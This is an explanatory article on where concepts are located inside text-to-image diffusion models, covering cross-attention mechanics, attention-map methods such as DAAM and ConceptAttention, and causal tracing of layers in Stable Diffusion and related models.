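# Where concepts are located in conditional generative models, and the role of cross-attention

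## How a prompt or class label reaches the output

A conditional generative model is a neural network that produces an image, a sound or a three-dimensional shape to match a condition, usually a short text (the prompt) or a class label such as "malamute". Most research on how these models work internally concerns images, and most of the models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. The models have dozens or hundreds of layers, which are successive stages of calculation, each with its own learned numbers, or weights. Researchers want to know which layers link a concept in the prompt to its appearance in the picture, partly because someone who knew this might be able to remove an artist's style or correct an outdated fact without retraining the model. In many models, the first place to look is cross-attention, the kind of layer that brings information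 from the text into positions in the image.

### Removing noise in steps

During training, a program takes a real image, mixes in random noise at a randomly chosen level $t$, and passes the result to the denoising network along with $t$ and the condition $c$. The network outputs an estimate of the noise. Training then adjusts the weights to shrink the squared error

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2\right]$$

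where $\epsilon$ is the noise that went in, $z_t$ is the noisy image and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate. The condition helps because it narrows down what could lie under the noise. A grey smear is easier to clean up if one knows it was a malamute.

Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, made this much cheaper by working on compressed images. A separate network, the autoencoder, shrinks each picture to a small grid before the noise goes in, and expands the cleaned grid back to pixels at the end. Stable Diffusion, the family of open models that grew out of this work, is the subject of many localisation studies. In version 1.5 a picture of 512×512 pixels becomes a 64×64 grid with four numbers at each point, according to *oboro* (2025), which reviews earlier models before presenting a new one. (An "image position"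 below is a point on a grid like this, not a pixel.)

To generate a picture, the sampler starts from pure noise and applies the same network again and again. Shao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, give the standard form of one step, here with the condition written in:

$$z_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{a_t}}\left(z_t - \frac{1-a_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar a_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\right) + \sigma_t n$$

The constants $a_t$, $\bar a_t$ and $\sigma_t$ come from a fixed schedule, and $n$ is fresh noise. Each step subtracts a portion of the estimated noise, rescales the result, and adds a little new noise. The number of steps varies a lot. Shao and colleagues ran one class-conditional model for 50 or 250 steps and a text-to-image model for 20, while SDXL Turbo, a model built for speed, needs between one and four. Every step uses the same weights, but a layer may matter for a concept at some steps and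 not at others, so a complete account of where a concept is located may have to include the steps as well as the layers.

Some newer models, such as Stable Diffusion 3, mix image and noise along a straight line and estimate the direction of that line instead of the noise. They still apply one network repeatedly, and that network still has to receive the condition.

### From words to vectors

The denoising network receives the prompt as a text embedding, which has one vector (a list of numbers) for each token (a word or piece of a word). A text encoder, a separate network trained beforehand, splits the prompt into tokens and produces these vectors. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, and gets 768 numbers per token. The larger model *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) joins the outputs of two CLIP-style encoders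 to get 2,048 numbers per token. *PIXART-α* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses T5, a language model trained on text alone, and allows 120 tokens where earlier models had a fixed 77.

A token's vector depends on both the token and its neighbours. In "a red ball", the vector for "ball" can already contain information about red. The text encoder is therefore a candidate location for concepts, and a possible source of errors that become visible only in the picture. Podell and colleagues describe a prompt for a penguin with a blue hat and red gloves that produced blue gloves and a red hat. They suspect the text encoders caused the swap, because training them to compress a whole caption into a single token may not teach them to bind each colour to its object.

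Text encoders also differ in what they contribute to the image. Stable Diffusion 3 has three, two CLIP models and one T5. In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) compared images generated with and without T5. Human raters preferred the images made without T5 50% of the time for visual appeal and 46% for following the prompt, but only 38% for spelling, so written text in an image depends on T5 much more than general appearance does.

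### Classifier-free guidance

Text-to-image models commonly use one more device at generation time, and it affects how to read any experiment on them. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network to work both with and without a condition, by replacing the condition with an empty "null" token in a random fraction of training examples. At each sampling step the network then runs twice, and the sampler combines the two estimates:

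$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)$$

With $w=0$ this is the ordinary conditional estimate. With a larger $w$ the sampler moves past that estimate, away from what the network would have produced with no prompt. Pictures match the condition more strongly and vary less. (If both estimates were exact, their difference would point towards images that an ideal classifier finds easier to label correctly. Ho and Salimans note that real networks give no such guarantee.)

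Stable Diffusion software usually quotes the guidance scale as $1+w$. *Training-Free Layout Control with Cross-Attention Guidance* (2023) reports the common setting of 7.5, which corresponds to $w=6.5$. If the conditional estimate for one number in the grid is 0.5 and the unconditional estimate is 0.3, the sampler uses 7.5 × 0.5 − 6.5 × 0.3 = 1.8. When an experimenter changes only the conditional run, the sampler therefore multiplies the resulting change in the conditional estimate by 7.5, so a layer with a modest effect on that estimate can seem decisive in the picture.

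### Inside one cross-attention layer

Cross-attention takes as input a vector $h_i$ for each image position $i$ and the text embedding, which contains a vector $c_j$ for each token $j$.

1. A learned matrix turns each image vector into a query, $q_i = W_Q h_i$.
2. Two more matrices turn each token vector into a key, $k_j = W_K c_j$, and a value, $v_j = W_V c_j$.
3. The layer scores each pair by multiplying query and key entry by entry, adding up, and dividing by the square root of their length $d$: $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$.
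4. The softmax function turns the scores at each position into positive weights that sum to one over the tokens: $a_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_m e^{s_{im}}$.
5. Each position receives the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$.
6. An output projection $W_O$ maps that sum back into the space of the image vectors, and the layer adds the result to $h_i$.

In practice, a layer runs steps 1 to 5 several times in parallel, in "heads" with their own small matrices, and the output projection merges the results. Rombach and colleagues' formula, $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt d)\,V$, ends at step 5. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) also includes the projection, which matters because it can enlarge or cancel a head's output.

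Here is a toy example with one attention head, two image positions and the three tokens of "a red ball". Position 1 is where the ball is forming and has the query (0, 2, 4, 0). Position 2 is in the background and has the query (2, 0, 0, 0). Queries and keys have four entries, so $\sqrt d = 2$. Values have only two entries, to keep the sums short.

| | "a" | "red" | "ball" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
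| Value | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Score at position 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Weight at position 1 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Score at position 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight at position 2 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The weighted sums are about (1.0, 0.7) at position 1 and (0.8, 0.2) at position 2. If the output projection copies both numbers and puts their difference in a third slot, the layer adds (1.0, 0.7, 0.3) to the first image vector and (0.8, 0.2, 0.6) to the second.

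The attention map of a token is its weight at every image position, so the map for "ball" is (0.67, 0.21), which is correctly higher at position 1. But "red" adds a longer vector there than "ball" does, even though "ball" has nearly three times the weight, because the value vector of "red" is larger. At position 2, the token "a" has more than half of the weight but adds nothing. In real layers too, a token with more weight can contribute less. The maps there are just bigger. On the finest grid of Stable Diffusion, each token has 4,096 weights, which researchers arrange as a 64×64 image, as *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) does for the word "car".

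### Where the text enters in different architectures

The older design for a denoising network is the U-Net, which shrinks the image grid in stages and then expands it again. It relies heavily on convolutions (layers that combine neighbouring positions) and self-attention (layers in which image positions exchange information). Probing studies suggest that self-attention determines details the prompt doesn't specify. Stable Diffusion 1.5 repeats a pattern of a convolutional block, then self-attention, then cross-attention. *Training-Free Layout Control with Cross-Attention Guidance* counts two such patterns in each of three blocks on the way down, one in the middle, and three in each of three blocks on the way up, for a total of 16 cross-attention layers. *P+* (2023) reports that the closely related version 1.4 has five cross-attention layers each at 64×64, 32×32 and 16×16, and one at 8×8.

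SDXL has 70 cross-attention layers, according to *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024). Podell and colleagues left text out of the finest grid and concentrated it on the coarser ones. *One-Step is Enough* (2024) describes text entering SDXL Turbo, which has the same kind of U-Net, through 11 transformer blocks. The two counts agree because five of these blocks have two cross-attention layers each and the other six have ten. A concept "in one block" of SDXL may therefore be spread over ten layers. Each layer divides further into heads, and the model has up to 1,300 of these, according to *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts* (2024).

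Every cross-attention layer in a U-Net usually receives the same text embedding, as Basu and colleagues point out, so an experimenter can give a few layers a different prompt and leave the rest unchanged. In some models, information about the prompt also enters by another route. SDXL, for example, also condenses the prompt into a single vector and adds it to the signal that encodes the noise level, so some information about the prompt bypasses cross-attention.

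Transformers, the newer design, drop the shrinking and expanding and pass the image through a stack of similar blocks. The original diffusion transformer took only class labels, through adaptive layer normalisation (scaling and shifting activations with numbers computed from the label). Chen and colleagues made PixArt-α by adding a cross-attention layer to each of the 28 blocks of an existing diffusion transformer, between self-attention and the feed-forward layer that processes each position by itself. They set the new layers' output projections to zero at the start of training, so that the layers at first added nothing and the older model's abilities survived. SANA, a later and faster transformer, also uses separate cross-attention layers for the text.

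Most current models do not use separate cross-attention layers. *TIDE* (2026) lists Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image among the leading systems built on diffusion transformers, and most such systems now use joint attention, which puts text and image tokens into one sequence where every token can attend to every other. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) describes an intermediate design in Google's Imagen, which mixes cross-attention with "hybrid" layers where image positions attend to text and image together. Esser and colleagues compared the options on the same training data. Their joint-attention model, with separate weights for text and image, beat a transformer with cross-attention on validation loss, CLIP score and FID. A transformer that joined the two sequences but used one set of weights for both did worse than the cross-attention version,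 so joining the sequences does not by itself explain the advantage.

*What Concepts Lie Within?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the matrix of attention weights in FLUX into four parts: text attending to text, text attending to image, image attending to text, and image attending to image. It treats the image-to-text part as equivalent to cross-attention in a U-Net, which is a useful approximation but hides some differences.

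- In a cross-attention layer the weights over text tokens must sum to one at every position. In FLUX, at 512×512 pixels, an image token spreads its weight over 512 text tokens and 1,024 image tokens, and the text can get almost all of it or almost none.
- The text vectors change on the way. *HeadRouter* (2024) notes that they evolve from block to block, so by the middle of the network the vector at the word "red" may contain information from other words, or from the picture.
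- *Untwisting RoPE* (2026) distinguishes two types of block in FLUX: dual-stream blocks, with separate query, key and value matrices for text and image, and single-stream blocks, where both share the same ones. An edit to the key matrix of a single-stream block therefore changes how the image reads from itself as well.

### What "where is the concept?" can mean

Researchers use the word "where" for three questions, and an answer to one is easily mistaken for an answer to another.

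One way to locate a concept is to find the region of the picture where it appears, such as the patch of grid that becomes the ball. Attention maps bear most directly on this kind of location. However, even a map that outlines the ball perfectly may come from a layer that isn't needed to produce the final image.

A set of layers, heads or directions carries the concept from the condition to the image, perhaps at certain steps. To find it, researchers intervene on one component by changing what it receives or passes on, hold everything else fixed, and check whether the concept, such as a ball, disappears from the image. If it does, the component helps carry the concept, but it need not contain any information about what a ball looks like.

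The weights that store a concept's appearance, such as a malamute's fur and ears, may be far from the layer where the word enters the model. In the toy example, cross-attention adds a weighted (4, 0) for the word "red", but those numbers produce red pixels only because of how later layers and the autoencoder process them. Editing weights tests where an appearance is stored more directly, but the results can be ambiguous because cutting the connection to a stored appearance can produce the same pictures as erasing it.

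Researchers do not always distinguish between layers that control a concept in the output and layers that store knowledge of it. Basu and colleagues, for example, give some layers a prompt without an artist's name and check whether the style disappears. They call the layers where it does "controlling layers", which fits the test well. But they also describe the procedure as finding where knowledge of the style "is stored", and swapping the prompt cannot show that by itself.

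### Scoring the results

An intervention study may involve thousands of images, so researchers rely on automatic measures such as the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches a text. CLIP turns each into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two (some papers multiply it by a constant). To test for a style or an object, Basu and colleagues score the altered images against the original prompt, and a drop counts as evidence that the concept is gone. For facts, such as who the British monarch is, they score the images against the updated prompt and look for a rise. A drop is ambiguous because the score covers the whole prompt and also falls if the intervention has ruined the image. If CLIP-style encoders bind colours to objects poorly, as Podell and colleagues suspect, the score will share this weakness with the models under study and often miss swapped colours.

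FID, the Fréchet inception distance, measures image quality over a whole collection. An image-recognition network converts a set of real and a set of generated images into vectors, and FID compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the two sets:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID is better. FID is calculated over a set of images and varies with the sample size and recognition network, so values from different papers are rarely directly comparable. FID rankings can also differ from human preferences. When Podell and colleagues asked users to pick the best of four images, SDXL won 36.9% of the time and SDXL with an extra refinement stage 48.4%, against 7.9% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 6.7% for version 2.1. SDXL nevertheless had the worst FID of the three models. Chen and colleagues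 likewise argue for human judgement over FID. FID is more reliable for comparing one model before and after an edit, on prompts unrelated to the edited concept, where a rise suggests that the edit has damaged something else.

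## Reading attention maps: which words act on which parts of the picture

The easiest way to study cross-attention is to save its weights during generation and look at them. But a 30-step run of a model with 1,300 heads produces 39,000 attention maps for each word, on grids of different sizes, so the best-known method begins by reducing them to a single map per word.

### One heat map per word

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, simply added the maps up. Their method, DAAM (short for "diffusion attentive attribution maps"), enlarges every map for a word $k$ to the size of the image, using smooth interpolation to fill the gaps, and then sums over steps $t$, layers $l$ and heads $h$:

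$$D_k[x,y] = \sum_{t,l,h} \tilde{A}_k^{(t,l,h)}[x,y]$$

Here $\tilde{A}$ is an enlarged map, $[x,y]$ is a pixel, and the sum is a heat map. DAAM turns the heat map into an outline by keeping the pixels that reach some fraction of the map's highest value; a fraction of 0.4 worked best.

If the heat maps are any good, the one for "cat" should cover the cat. Tang and colleagues generated 200 images with Stable Diffusion 2.0, and two annotators outlined the objects from each prompt by hand. Half of the prompts were captions from COCO, a standard photo dataset, and the other half were COCO captions with the nouns swapped at random. The score was mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area that map and outline share, divided by the area that either one covers, averaged over objects and given here as a percentage. On COCO's 80 object classes, DAAM scored 64.8 with ordinary captions and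 60.8 with swapped nouns. Marking the whole image as the object scored 20.4, the better of two unsupervised segmentation methods scored 35.8, and the best model trained on COCO's own outlines scored 84.0. (DAAM knew the prompt and the unsupervised methods didn't, which probably explains part of its lead over them.)

Outlines only make sense for nouns, so Tang and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate the attention maps for other words. The crowdworkers rated the maps for adjectives and verbs close to "good" and those for numerals and adverbs closer to "fair".

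The maps are also useful for studying failures. A prompt such as "a giraffe and a zebra" often produces only one of the two animals. Across 1,000 prompts of this form, both objects appeared 52% of the time when they belonged to the same category and 61% of the time when they didn't. The maps overlapped about twice as much for same-category pairs as for different-category pairs (46.7 against 22.9 mIoU), and images with heavily overlapping maps were usually wrong. The overlap might cause the failure by merging the animals, but it could equally be a result of the failure, since both words' maps can only fall on the same animal if the picture contains just a giraffe.

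Adjectives' attention maps spread beyond the objects they describe. In "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", the map for "rusty" covered much of the shed as well as the shovel. When Tang and colleagues changed "rusty" to "wooden", the shed became wooden too, even though they had forced the new image to reuse the old one's attention maps. Because changing the word is an intervention, the result is stronger evidence than a heat map that the adjective affects the shed.

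### Generating from one prompt with another prompt's maps

*Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* introduced the technique of reusing maps. It generates two images in parallel from the same starting noise, one for each prompt. At each step, it replaces the second run's cross-attention weights with the first run's but keeps the second prompt's value vectors. Position $i$ in the second run then receives $\sum_j a_{ij} v^*_j$, where $a_{ij}$ are the first run's weights and $v^*_j$ are the second prompt's values.

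Suppose the prompt in the toy example changes from "a red ball" to "a blue ball", and the value of "blue" is (−4, 0). With the old weights, the sums become about (−1.0, 0.7) where the ball is forming and (−0.8, 0.2) in the background. The colour signal changes sign everywhere but is still strongest at the ball.

The experiments used Google's Imagen. Changing the prompt from "lemon cake" to "pumpkin cake" without reusing the attention maps from the first prompt gave a completely different cake, even with the same starting noise. With those maps, the cake kept its shape, and some lemons in the corner became pumpkins. Reusing only the map for "butterfly" preserved the butterfly while everything around it changed. Multiplying one word's map by a constant made that word's effect stronger or weaker, for example adding snow to a mountain or removing it.

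So the maps causally affect the layout, since changing the weights changes it even when the noise and the new prompt are held fixed. Reusing the maps at every step while changing "bicycle" to "car" produced a bicycle again, but stopping partway gave a car in the old composition, because the network settles the composition in the early steps. The evidence is limited to example images, without success rates. The method also overwrites the chosen words' maps in every layer and head together, so we can't tell which layers or heads mattered.

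*Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues against copying cross-attention maps when editing an image. In its tests, copying these maps in all layers often prevented the edit. For example, a dog did not fully turn into a rabbit, and a black car did not turn coral. Copying only the self-attention maps in layers 4 to 14 preserved the picture's structure and allowed the edit to succeed.

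Their explanation is that a cross-attention map contains traces of the word as well as its position. To test this, they trained small classifiers to name which of ten colours appeared in prompts like "a red car", using attention maps alone. Averaged over the five colours they report, accuracy was 84% from the map of the colour word, 43% from the map of "car", and 10% from the map of "a", which is what guessing would give. Self-attention maps also gave about 10%. A classifier can exploit any regularity, including a map's overall brightness, so these results don't show that the denoising network uses the traces. The above-chance result for "car" is expected, though, because the word's key comes from a text vector that can already contain the colour.

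Joint-attention models show a similar division of roles. Shin, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing*, edited pictures in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX by copying only the image tokens' queries and keys during the early steps. Copying the whole attention matrix combined the old prompt's attention weights with the new prompt's values and could change the image in unwanted ways. Overwriting either cross-attention or the attention between image positions can therefore preserve a layout, but the second method interferes less with the new words.

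### Maps in joint-attention transformers

Joint attention gives two maps for every word, one from image tokens attending to text and one from text tokens attending to the image. Shin and colleagues found that the image-to-text maps outlined objects better in most blocks of FLUX. This is because the softmax makes each token's weights over all tokens add up to one. When a word like "sky" attends to the image, it has to spread a fixed total over a large area. When the image attends to text, each position has its own total, so the whole sky can have high values at once.

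The maps were noisier in larger models. Shin and colleagues compared the maps from each block with masks from a segmentation model on 100 prompts. Combining the maps from the five best blocks gave cleaner results than averaging over all blocks. The earliest and latest blocks were the noisiest.

*ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) obtained much more accurate maps from FLUX by comparing the outputs of attention instead of reading its weights.

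1. The user chooses some words, such as "dog", "grass" and "sky", which need not be in the prompt. The T5 text encoder turns each into a concept vector.
2. In each dual-stream block, the concept vectors pass through the same query, key and value matrices as the text. They attend to the image and to one another, but the image and the prompt ignore them, so the picture stays exactly as it was.
3. The attention layer now has an output vector for every concept and every image position. The dot product of the two measures how similar they are, and a softmax over the concepts at each position turns the similarities into a map.

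Helbling and colleagues tested on real photographs with added noise and averaged the maps from the last ten dual-stream blocks. The scores are mean intersection over union (mIoU).

| Method | ImageNet-Segmentation | PascalVOC, one class per image | PascalVOC, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM on SDXL | 65 | 56 | 11 |
| Raw attention weights in FLUX | 60 | 55 | 27 |
| ConceptAttention | 71 | 76 | 51 |

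The advantage was largest when a photograph contained several kinds of object and the method had to tell them apart. Comparing value vectors instead of attention outputs scored only 30 on ImageNet-Segmentation, and concept vectors that could not attend to the image scored 35. The information that concept vectors collect from the image is therefore essential to the result. However, the raw-attention baseline uses text queries and image keys, the direction Shin and colleagues found less accurate. A stronger baseline might narrow the gap, though probably not close it.

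This success is odd if one wants to explain generation, because the concept vectors give the best maps in the table but are designed to have no effect on the picture. The maps show that FLUX represents a dog at certain positions in a form that matches the word "dog", but they don't show that the word "dog" in a prompt caused the dog to appear there.

### When "carrot" attends to an eggplant

A word's map can also fall on the wrong object. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) used Stable Diffusion 2 as a classifier. The program adds noise to an image and picks the prompt with which the network predicts that noise best. For one image containing a carrot and an eggplant, a DAAM-style map for the word "carrot" fell on the carrot when the prompt was "an orange carrot and another object", but moved to the eggplant when the prompt was "a purple carrot and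 another object".

The attention pattern was nearly the same for images of fruit and vegetables in unnatural colours, where "carrot" again went to whichever object had the colour in the prompt. The pattern therefore does not seem to come from the model having learned that carrots are orange. Fathi and colleagues conclude that routing by colour is intrinsic to the cross-attention mechanism, but their experiment can't separate that from an effect of the text encoder. In "a purple carrot", the vector for "carrot" probably contains some information about the colour before cross-attention begins, just as the map for "car" contained traces of its colour in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. Encoding "carrot" separately from "purple" would help to decide between the two explanations.

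What the classifier did with the images makes the maps harder to interpret. On naturally coloured images it chose the other object's colour 64% of the time and the right colour 21% of the time. On unnaturally coloured ones the figures were 34% and 62%. The classifier's preference reversed and the attention pattern didn't, so the maps for "carrot" would have been a poor guide to its decisions. (The setting also differs from ordinary generation. The objects were already in the picture, whereas a generator can paint a carrot purple instead of looking for something purple.)

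One can check a word's attention map against its effect on the image by deleting the word from the prompt. Maliha and Hougen (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, recorded the cross-attention maps of Stable Diffusion, removed one word from the prompt, and generated again from the same random seed. They also gave each head a "spike score", which measures how much the distribution of its token contributions changes when the word is removed. They report that heads specialise and that the patterns shift over the denoising steps.

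Deleting a word tests whether the word matters, which a heat map alone cannot do. But it is an imprecise test of the map, because the text encoder re-encodes the shortened prompt. This changes the vectors of the remaining words too, and every cross-attention layer receives the new embedding. A head with a high spike score has reacted to the deletion, but the change in the picture may have come through other heads.

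### Why a large weight can mean little

Even when a map falls on the right object, the token may add little there, like "a" in the toy example. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measured how much this matters in four language models. They ranked tokens by various measures of importance, blanked out the value vectors of the top-ranked ones, and recorded how much worse the model's predictions became. Raw attention weights were the worst guide. Multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector helped, and it helped further to take into account whether that vector points in the same direction as the layer's total output, since a vector that points the other way cancels part of the rest. These were language models, but the weighted sum is the same in an image generator. (The attention contribution applies the same idea to diffusion transformers.)

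Image generators also put large attention weights on tokens that carry little or no meaning. *Padding Tone* (2025) examined padding tokens, which extend a short prompt to a fixed length. In SDXL, only the prompt and end-of-text tokens had high attention in the main areas of the image, but in FLUX many padding tokens did too. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for "sinks", positions that receive far more attention than their content justifies. In FLUX.1, one fixed position in the text was the strongest sink in 13% of heads, and the bottom-left corner of the picture was among the five strongest in 18%.

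Li and colleagues then intervened at the sink positions, and some of these changes had little effect on the diffusion models' scores. Disrupting the heads with the strongest sinks had a larger effect on average than disrupting other heads. A head can therefore affect the picture even when changing the position it attends to most has little effect.

Adding maps together creates another problem because DAAM counts every layer's weights equally, including those of a layer whose output barely changes the image. Tang and colleagues found that all layers and steps improved the segmentation score, but a layer can improve that score without being necessary for generating the image. The sum also hides differences between layers. *Seg4Diff* (2025) found strong alignment between words and image regions in layer 9 of a joint-attention transformer, with individual heads attending to different parts of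 the same object. Other methods keep some of this detail. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) uses scores for how strongly each head responds to a concept, and *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) compares maps step by step.

If we keep the maps separate, we can identify a layer, head and step at which the map for "rusty" highlights the shed. But the rust in the picture may depend on another layer, where the map is blurred but the value vector is large, on the text encoder, or on self-attention that spreads the texture from the shovel to the wall.

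## Corrupting the prompt and restoring one component at a time

To find out which layer the rust on the shed depends on, a researcher has to interfere with the model while it generates the picture. Causal tracing does this by first spoiling the prompt, so that the concept disappears, and then repairing one component inside the model to see whether the concept comes back. Researchers had already used the technique on language models, where it traced factual knowledge to feed-forward layers in the middle of the network. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, brought it to Stable Diffusion 1.4. (Several of them later wrote the 2024 study of "controlling layers" mentioned earlier.)

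### Three runs of one model

For a caption such as "airplane in the style of van gogh", the model runs three times.

1. In the clean run, it generates the picture normally, and the program saves the activations of each layer at every step.
2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the input vectors of "van gogh", and the picture loses the style.
3. The restored run repeats the corrupted one, except that a single layer gets its clean activations back at every step.

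If the style returns, the layer is a "causal state". To measure the return, Basu and colleagues use the CLIP score $s$ between an image and the original caption $c$. If $x_l$ is the image after restoring layer $l$ and $x_{\text{corr}}$ is the corrupted image, the indirect effect of the layer is

$$\left|\,s(x_l, c) - s(x_{\text{corr}}, c)\,\right|$$

averaged over captions. If the corrupted image scores 0.20 and the restored one 0.28, for example, the effect is 0.08. The corrupted score is the same whichever layer one restores, so they drop it and compare layers by the restored score alone.

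Basu and colleagues used a CLIP score threshold to decide which layers count as causal. For each attribute, such as style or colour, people judged whether the restored images for ten captions were faithful to their captions. The researchers then averaged the CLIP score for each layer that succeeded on all ten, and used the lowest average as the threshold for a much larger set of captions. This ties the score to human judgement, but ten captions are a small sample, and the number of layers counted as causal depends on the threshold.

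The larger set combined lists of words with fixed templates. It contained 168 captions for objects ("a photo of a vase in a room"), 560 for style, 560 for colour ("a blue car") and 56 for actions ("a giraffe eating"). Basu and colleagues also wrote 96 captions each for viewpoint and for the number of objects, but did not focus on them because Stable Diffusion often got these wrong even in the clean run, so restoring a layer could not recover them.

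### Which layers bring a concept back in Stable Diffusion

Of the 70 U-Net layers that could be restored, 16 were cross-attention layers. Causal layers occurred throughout the network, most densely in the upsampling path, and differed between attributes. The table gives examples for each attribute.

| Attribute | Restoring this layer brought it back | Restoring this layer usually did not |
|---|---|---|
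| Object | A convolutional block in the second stage down | The first cross-attention layer |
| Style | The first self-attention layer | The last cross-attention layer on the way down |
| Colour | A feed-forward layer in the second stage down | The feed-forward layer in the middle block |
| Action | The cross-attention layer in the middle block | The last cross-attention layer on the way down |

Most cross-attention layers were not causal for any attribute. The exception in the middle block works on the coarsest grid, where each position covers a large part of the image. That may suit actions, since running and sitting differ mainly in how the whole body is arranged.

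This result is surprising for the layers that bring in the text, but the test is hard for them to pass. When the program restores one cross-attention layer, the other 15 still receive the corrupted prompt. If several layers normally supply "van gogh" together, none of them may be able to do it alone, and all of them will test negative. A negative result therefore shows that a layer isn't sufficient by itself, but doesn't show that the model could do without it. Prompt swapping, which changes the text that a group of layers receives and leaves the rest of the prompt intact, finds small groups of cross-attention layers that control the same attributes.

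The positive results also need careful interpretation. Restoring the first self-attention layer brought back the style, but in Stable Diffusion this layer comes before any cross-attention layer, so no text information has reached it at the first step. If the clean and corrupted runs start from the same noise, the layer's activations at that step are identical in both. They can differ only from the second step onwards, when the clean run's image has begun to look like a Van Gogh. Restoring the layer copies information from that image into the corrupted run. This shows that the layer can pass on a style already in the image, but not that the style is stored there.

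Basu and colleagues ran a harsher version of the test, which raises the same issue. They restored one convolutional block and replaced the whole text embedding with noise in every cross-attention layer after it. In their example images the requested object still appeared, so the later layers didn't need the text once the restored activations were in place. But those activations came from a run in which cross-attention received the correct prompt at every step, so they may already have contained most of the object.

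There may also be a simple reason why convolutional blocks did well. The ones in Stable Diffusion add their result to their input and pass on the sum, whereas an attention layer produces only an addition to the image vectors. If the program replaced each component's output, restoring a convolutional block replaced everything the network had computed up to that point along the main path, and restoring an attention layer replaced one contribution. (This can't explain the results for style and colour, where the successful layers were self-attention and feed-forward layers.)

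The results for the text encoder were much simpler. It has 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer and a feed-forward layer, and Basu and colleagues restored these 24 layers separately at individual tokens. For all four attributes, the only causal state was the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject, such as the end of "van gogh". They found the same result in the larger text encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1. Their fast weight-editing method, DiffQuickFix, edits this layer, and it failed when they applied it to the encoder's other self-attention layers.

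The token's position makes sense because a token in CLIP's text encoder can draw only on the tokens before it, so the last token of a name is the first one that can represent the whole name. The depth is harder to explain. Restoring an early component lets the clean information spread to later tokens, while restoring a late one comes after the noise has reached them. But if this were the reason, restoring the feed-forward layer immediately afterwards should have worked nearly as well, and it didn't.

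### The same test on other models

In 2024, Basu and colleagues repeated the tracing on several other models. Stable Diffusion 2.1 again had causal layers throughout its U-Net. SDXL had far fewer, about 5% of its layers. They found no strong causal state in the U-Net of DeepFloyd, an open model that follows the design of Google's Imagen and uses a T5 text encoder. Neither SDXL nor DeepFloyd had a causal state in its text encoder.

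The test counts only layers that can restore a concept on their own, so the 5% figure does not necessarily mean that SDXL stores its concepts in fewer places. SDXL has so many cross-attention layers that each may contribute only a little, in which case few would pass the test even if many take part. DeepFloyd is a clearer example. It draws the objects people ask for, so its U-Net must carry them somehow, and the absence of strong causal states suggests only that no single layer is enough.

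Basu and colleagues conclude that a unique causal state in the text encoder arises only when a model uses one CLIP encoder by itself. This fits the models they tested, but those models are few and differ in many ways. For example, SDXL has two CLIP encoders, and restoring a layer in one leaves the noise in the other. Restoring the same layer in both at once would show whether SDXL processes the prompt differently or just has a second corrupted input.

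### What the text encoder has settled beforehand

Tracing shows where in the text encoder a repair works, but it reveals little about what the encoder has computed by the time the denoising network receives the prompt. *Diffusion Lens* (Toker, Orgad and colleagues, 2024) examines this by stopping the text encoder early. It takes the token vectors from an intermediate layer, applies the encoder's final normalisation, and passes the result to the denoising network as if it were the finished text embedding. The resulting image shows what the denoising network can generate from a partly processed prompt.

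They did this at every fourth layer in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DeepFloyd, and human annotators and GPT-4V answered tens of thousands of questions about the images. The main analysis covers prompts whose final-layer image was correct. In DeepFloyd, whose encoder has about 24 layers, single objects appeared between layers 4 and 16, objects with a colour between 16 and 20, and pairs such as "a red dog and a white cat" between 20 and 24. Earlier layers often produced the right objects in the wrong relation. For "a cake on a cloud", layer 8 produced a cake decorated with a cloud, layer 20 produced a cake with clouds as frosting, and only the last layer produced a cake on a cloud.

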